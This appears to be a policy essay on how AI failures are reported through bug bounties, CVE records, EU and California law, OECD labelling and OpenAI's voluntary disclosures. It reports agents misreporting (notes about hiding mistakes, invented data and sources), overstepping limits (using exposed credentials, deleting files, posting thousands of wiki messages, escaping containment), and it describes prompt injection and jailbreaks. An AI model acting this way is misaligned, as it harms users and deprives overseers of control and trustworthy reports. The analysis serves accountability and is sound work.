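Eight companies excluded flaws with no demonstrable security impact, seven excluded expected model behaviour, and five excluded results that were hard to reproduce. Google rejected jailbreaks partly because they affect only the user's own session. These are sensible limits for a programme that has to verify each report and pay for it. But Piao and colleagues also found that most public AI incidents involve unsafe content, which the policies are least likely to accept.

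Some companies have started separate programmes for such problems. In March, OpenAI (2026) launched a safety bounty that accepts reports of attacks in which a third party's text hijacks a user's agent and leaks the user's data, provided the attack works at least half the time. A researcher who found the hidden text that made the office assistant email a contract could claim a reward if it worked on 60% of visits, but not on 40%. At 40%, an attacker who lured 100 people to the page could still expect about 40 contracts.

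The announcement doesn't specify how many attempts a reviewer should make. With ten attempts, an attack with a true success rate of 40% has a 37% chance of succeeding at least five times and qualifying. An attack with a true success rate of 60% has a 17% chance of not qualifying.

The chatbot that gave a patient the wrong dose is harder to report. OpenAI considers unlisted flaws case by case if they lead directly to harm and have a specific remedy, which a wrong answer may not have. Under its May 2026 bounty policy, Anthropic excludes hallucinations, jailbreaks and harmful content, and asks people to report them to a separate email address. The policy doesn't mention prompt injection, so a reviewer could treat the emailed contract either as a software flaw or as an excluded problem with the model's responses.

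The reward for finding a jailbreak can depend entirely on the kind of harm it helps with. OpenAI's safety bounty excludes jailbreaks, but its *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) offered $25,000 for the first prompt that made the model answer five biological safety questions. A jailbreak that worked equally well for fraud wouldn't have qualified. OpenAI has good reason to spend more on biological risks, but the number of jailbreak reports it receives for each kind of harm will partly reflect which kinds it pays for.

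### When an AI flaw gets a CVE record

A CVE record is public, so other companies can learn from it. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) define a vulnerability as a weakness in a product that someone can exploit to damage confidentiality, integrity or availability. A CNA must not decide whether to issue a record based solely on whether the product uses AI or runs in the cloud. If it still can't decide after a reasonable effort, it should issue one.

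The emailed contract fits this definition, but the wrong dose doesn't, because nobody exploited anything. Most jailbreaks probably don't fit either, because under the rules, getting past an "inherently imperfect" detection technique isn't normally a vulnerability, and a safety classifier is one of those techniques.

The vendor usually has the first chance to decide whether a flaw gets a CVE record. OpenAI is a CNA for its own products, and Anthropic became one on 28 July 2026, as Callahan reported for the news site Forkast. OpenAI's (2025) policy excludes jailbreaks, hallucinations and policy bypasses. OpenAI also generally issues no records for problems on its own servers. If the office assistant's vendor had the same policy and ran the assistant on its own servers, the flaw would probably get no record, though the same flaw could get one in software that customers install. For example,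 customers can run GitLab on their own machines, and it has a CVE record for a prompt injection that exposed a private entry in a project, according to CIRCL's *Common Weakness Enumeration*, a database run by Luxembourg's computer incident response centre.

The rules also recommend a record when other people need to assess their own risk, as a company does when its contracts may have leaked. This counts against one argument for leaving out server-side flaws, which is that customers have nothing to install.

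A researcher who disagrees with the vendor has a stronger position if the flaw is already public. A supervising organisation must then decide whether the flaw is a vulnerability if the vendor refuses or doesn't answer within 72 hours. If the flaw is still secret and the vendor says it isn't a vulnerability, the researcher has to open a formal dispute. Yet Anthropic's bounty policy asks researchers not to publish anything without the company's written agreement.

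NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* argues for keeping most model behaviour out of the CVE catalogue. A CVE record should identify a particular flaw that someone can fix, and NVIDIA says a record for one model would merely restate that all models can be manipulated. Its one possible exception is a deliberately poisoned model. The CVE Board (2025) heard a similar view from its AI working group, which was drafting guidance and thought that most problems arise in applications.

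NVIDIA compares the model to the database in an SQL injection attack, where the database works as designed and the application around it is at fault. The comparison is only partly convincing, because SQL injection has a reliable fix and prompt injection does not. Customers can use vulnerability records filed against applications to see what to patch, but those records leave out the weakness that the applications share.

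The rules also affect how many records that weakness produces. Suppose 200 companies build assistants on the same model and all the assistants can be hijacked. Each assistant should get its own record if there is a secure way to use the model; otherwise, one record should cover them all. Experts could reasonably disagree about whether a confirmation step makes an assistant secure, so the same problem could count once or 200 times in a ranking like MITRE's.

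By mid-November 2026, CIRCL listed 29 vulnerabilities under CWE's type for prompt injection, in a year with about 100,000 new CVE records. Other prompt injection flaws may be listed under broader types. Still, public databases exclude many hosted products, which supports the suggestion that OWASP found few prompt injection incidents partly because these databases don't record them.

### What the law counts as an incident

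The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, defines a serious incident by its result. The incident must lead, directly or indirectly, to one of these:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

Providers of the most capable general-purpose models must report such incidents to the EU's AI Office, within two days for the most severe and 15 days for others, according to Fortune (2026). The EU code of practice also covers serious cybersecurity breaches, with a five-day deadline. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* notes that these reports go to authorities, not the public.

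California's SB 53, enacted in 2025, uses the term "critical safety incident" and sets a higher threshold. It covers unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) or loss of control of a model, if either causes death or injury. It also covers harm from a "catastrophic risk", which the law defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring also counts, even if no one is injured, provided this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Developers normally have 15 days to report an incident to the state's emergency services office, which is to publish anonymised summaries.

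The table applies all these definitions to the two examples.

| Route | Emailed contract | Wrong dose |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's safety bounty | Yes, if the attack works at least half the time | Only case by case |
| Anthropic's bounty | Unclear | No |
| CVE record | Yes under the rules, but unlikely for a hosted product under a policy like OpenAI's | No |
| EU AI Act | Probably not, unless the loss is very serious | Yes, if the patient dies or is seriously harmed |
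| California's SB 53 | No | Probably not, even if the patient dies |

If the patient dies, only the EU clearly requires a report, and that report is confidential. The requirement also has little effect if the model's provider never hears about the death. A hospital or a company that built the chatbot on somebody else's model may know far more about what happened than the provider does.

OpenAI's procedures appear to follow the legal categories. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* has a section on identifying and reporting "critical safety incidents", the term used in California's law. The framework's risk tiers match the four systemic risks in the EU code. These include harmful manipulation, although OpenAI's Preparedness Framework no longer tracks persuasion.

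### Labelling the incidents that get through

Even failures that become public must be labelled before anyone can count them. The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, runs a monitor that uses AI to sort news stories into incidents, where harm has occurred, and hazards, where it could occur. The monitor labels its entry *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026) an incident because users lost data. It labels the deception described in *OpenAI and Apollo Research Warn of Deceptive Behaviors in Advanced AI Models* (2025) a hazard because nobody had reported actual harm.

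The distinction is clear in those cases but less so for the emailed contract. If nobody opens the message, one rater might call it a hazard, while another might count the loss of confidentiality as harm. The monitor's summaries can add to the uncertainty. The OECD's *OpenAI Investigates AI Agents Escaping Containment and Causing Security Breaches* (2026) describes breaches at two outside companies but also says that no agents left OpenAI's network. Both may be true if the agents attacked the companies' systems while running on OpenAI's, but a rater could easily misunderstand what had escaped.

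Rao and colleagues report that GPT-4o matched human category labels for 84% of 50 risks from model cards and 83% of the risks in the MIT repository. Many of the mismatches were risks that fitted two categories, so neither label was really wrong. But these checks used short statements of risk, and a news story about an incident may describe several harms. The team had GPT-4o label each incident three times and kept the categories it chose at least twice. This removes random variation, but not mistakes that the model makes every time.

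A missing category distorted the results more visibly than disagreement did. The researchers sorted the risks from model cards into MIT's taxonomy and into an older one from Google DeepMind, which has no category for a system's own failures and limitations. Discrimination and toxicity accounted for 44% of the risks under MIT's taxonomy, but the closest DeepMind category accounted for more than 62% because GPT-4o had put many technical failures there. Anyone who saw only the DeepMind version would have greatly overestimated how much developers worried about bias.

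Researchers could check for the same problem in incident data by having several people and a model independently label 200 incidents, with "other" as an option. If agreement were low for fraud and misinformation, a rise in either category might mean only that the labelling had changed.

### Failures that OpenAI chose to publish

In September 2026, OpenAI introduced a voluntary system for publishing cases of misalignment, in which AI agents pursue aims their developer didn't intend. *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) describes the system's first six cases, which are a useful test of whether voluntary disclosure can cover what the other routes leave out. In two, models in training left themselves notes about ignoring their usual constraints or hiding mistakes. Two others involved invented data or an invented source. In the last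 two, agents exchanged messages or files without permission through an internal software repository or public websites.

Most of these cases had no other reporting channel. Bounty hunters can't see a company's training runs, and the CVE rules advise against records for products that were never public. The notes and invented answers caused no known harm that would trigger a report under EU law. California's deception category comes closest to covering the notes about hiding mistakes, but it would apply only if they showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. The exception is a case that a security team would probably have investigated anyway, because the model had used exposed credentials without authorisation before it invented the data.

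OpenAI's system did capture failures that fit no established category, but the system exists because of a case the company hadn't published. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026), outside researchers led by the Nightingale Collective found roughly 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on a German software wiki that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade.

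According to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, OpenAI said it had considered the posts "an instance of misalignment similar to the ones we'd shared". It also said that developers had no clear standard for reporting misalignment that didn't look like a security incident. The lack of a standard is a real problem, but it doesn't fully explain the omission, because OpenAI did have a category for what happened and seems to have decided that it had already published enough examples. CVE, by contrast, gives a second SQL injection flaw its own record even though that type of flaw is already well known.

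Fortune reported that the European Commission later confirmed it had received a report from OpenAI about the wiki, but wouldn't say when. The Next Web argues that the case doesn't fit cleanly into any of the EU code's categories. If OpenAI filed its report before the researchers published theirs, it was more open with regulators than with the public; if not, the researchers' work may have prompted OpenAI to file.

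ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought* cites a Reuters report, based on the work of six independent investigators, that OpenAI's agents had used ten other websites to communicate. The agents' activity was closer to spam than to hacking, which may be why no victim had reported it as an attack.

A missing category can't explain every delay. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* that OpenAI published further cases in October involving financial, medical and government data. OpenAI rated two of them "critical" but didn't find or disclose them until months after they happened. Cases like these would be much easier to recognise as security problems than posts on an abandoned wiki, so faster detection would probably have helped more than a new category.

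Voluntary publication also makes companies hard to compare. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, lists 24 incidents from public documents in *Documented AI Agent Incidents*. Of these, 21 came from Anthropic's reports on its models and three from an OpenAI blog post. Anthropic's models may not misbehave more than others, since a company that publishes nothing would have no incidents on such a list. Companies shared two more incidents anonymously, so some will evidently disclose more if nobody can identify them.

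Forlini reports that OpenAI wants to develop a more objective framework with other developers, regulators and standards bodies. If that framework covered only new kinds of behaviour, a company could again leave out an incident like the wiki posts because it repeated a known problem. It would be better for companies to report how often each known kind occurs, along with any case that fits none of them.
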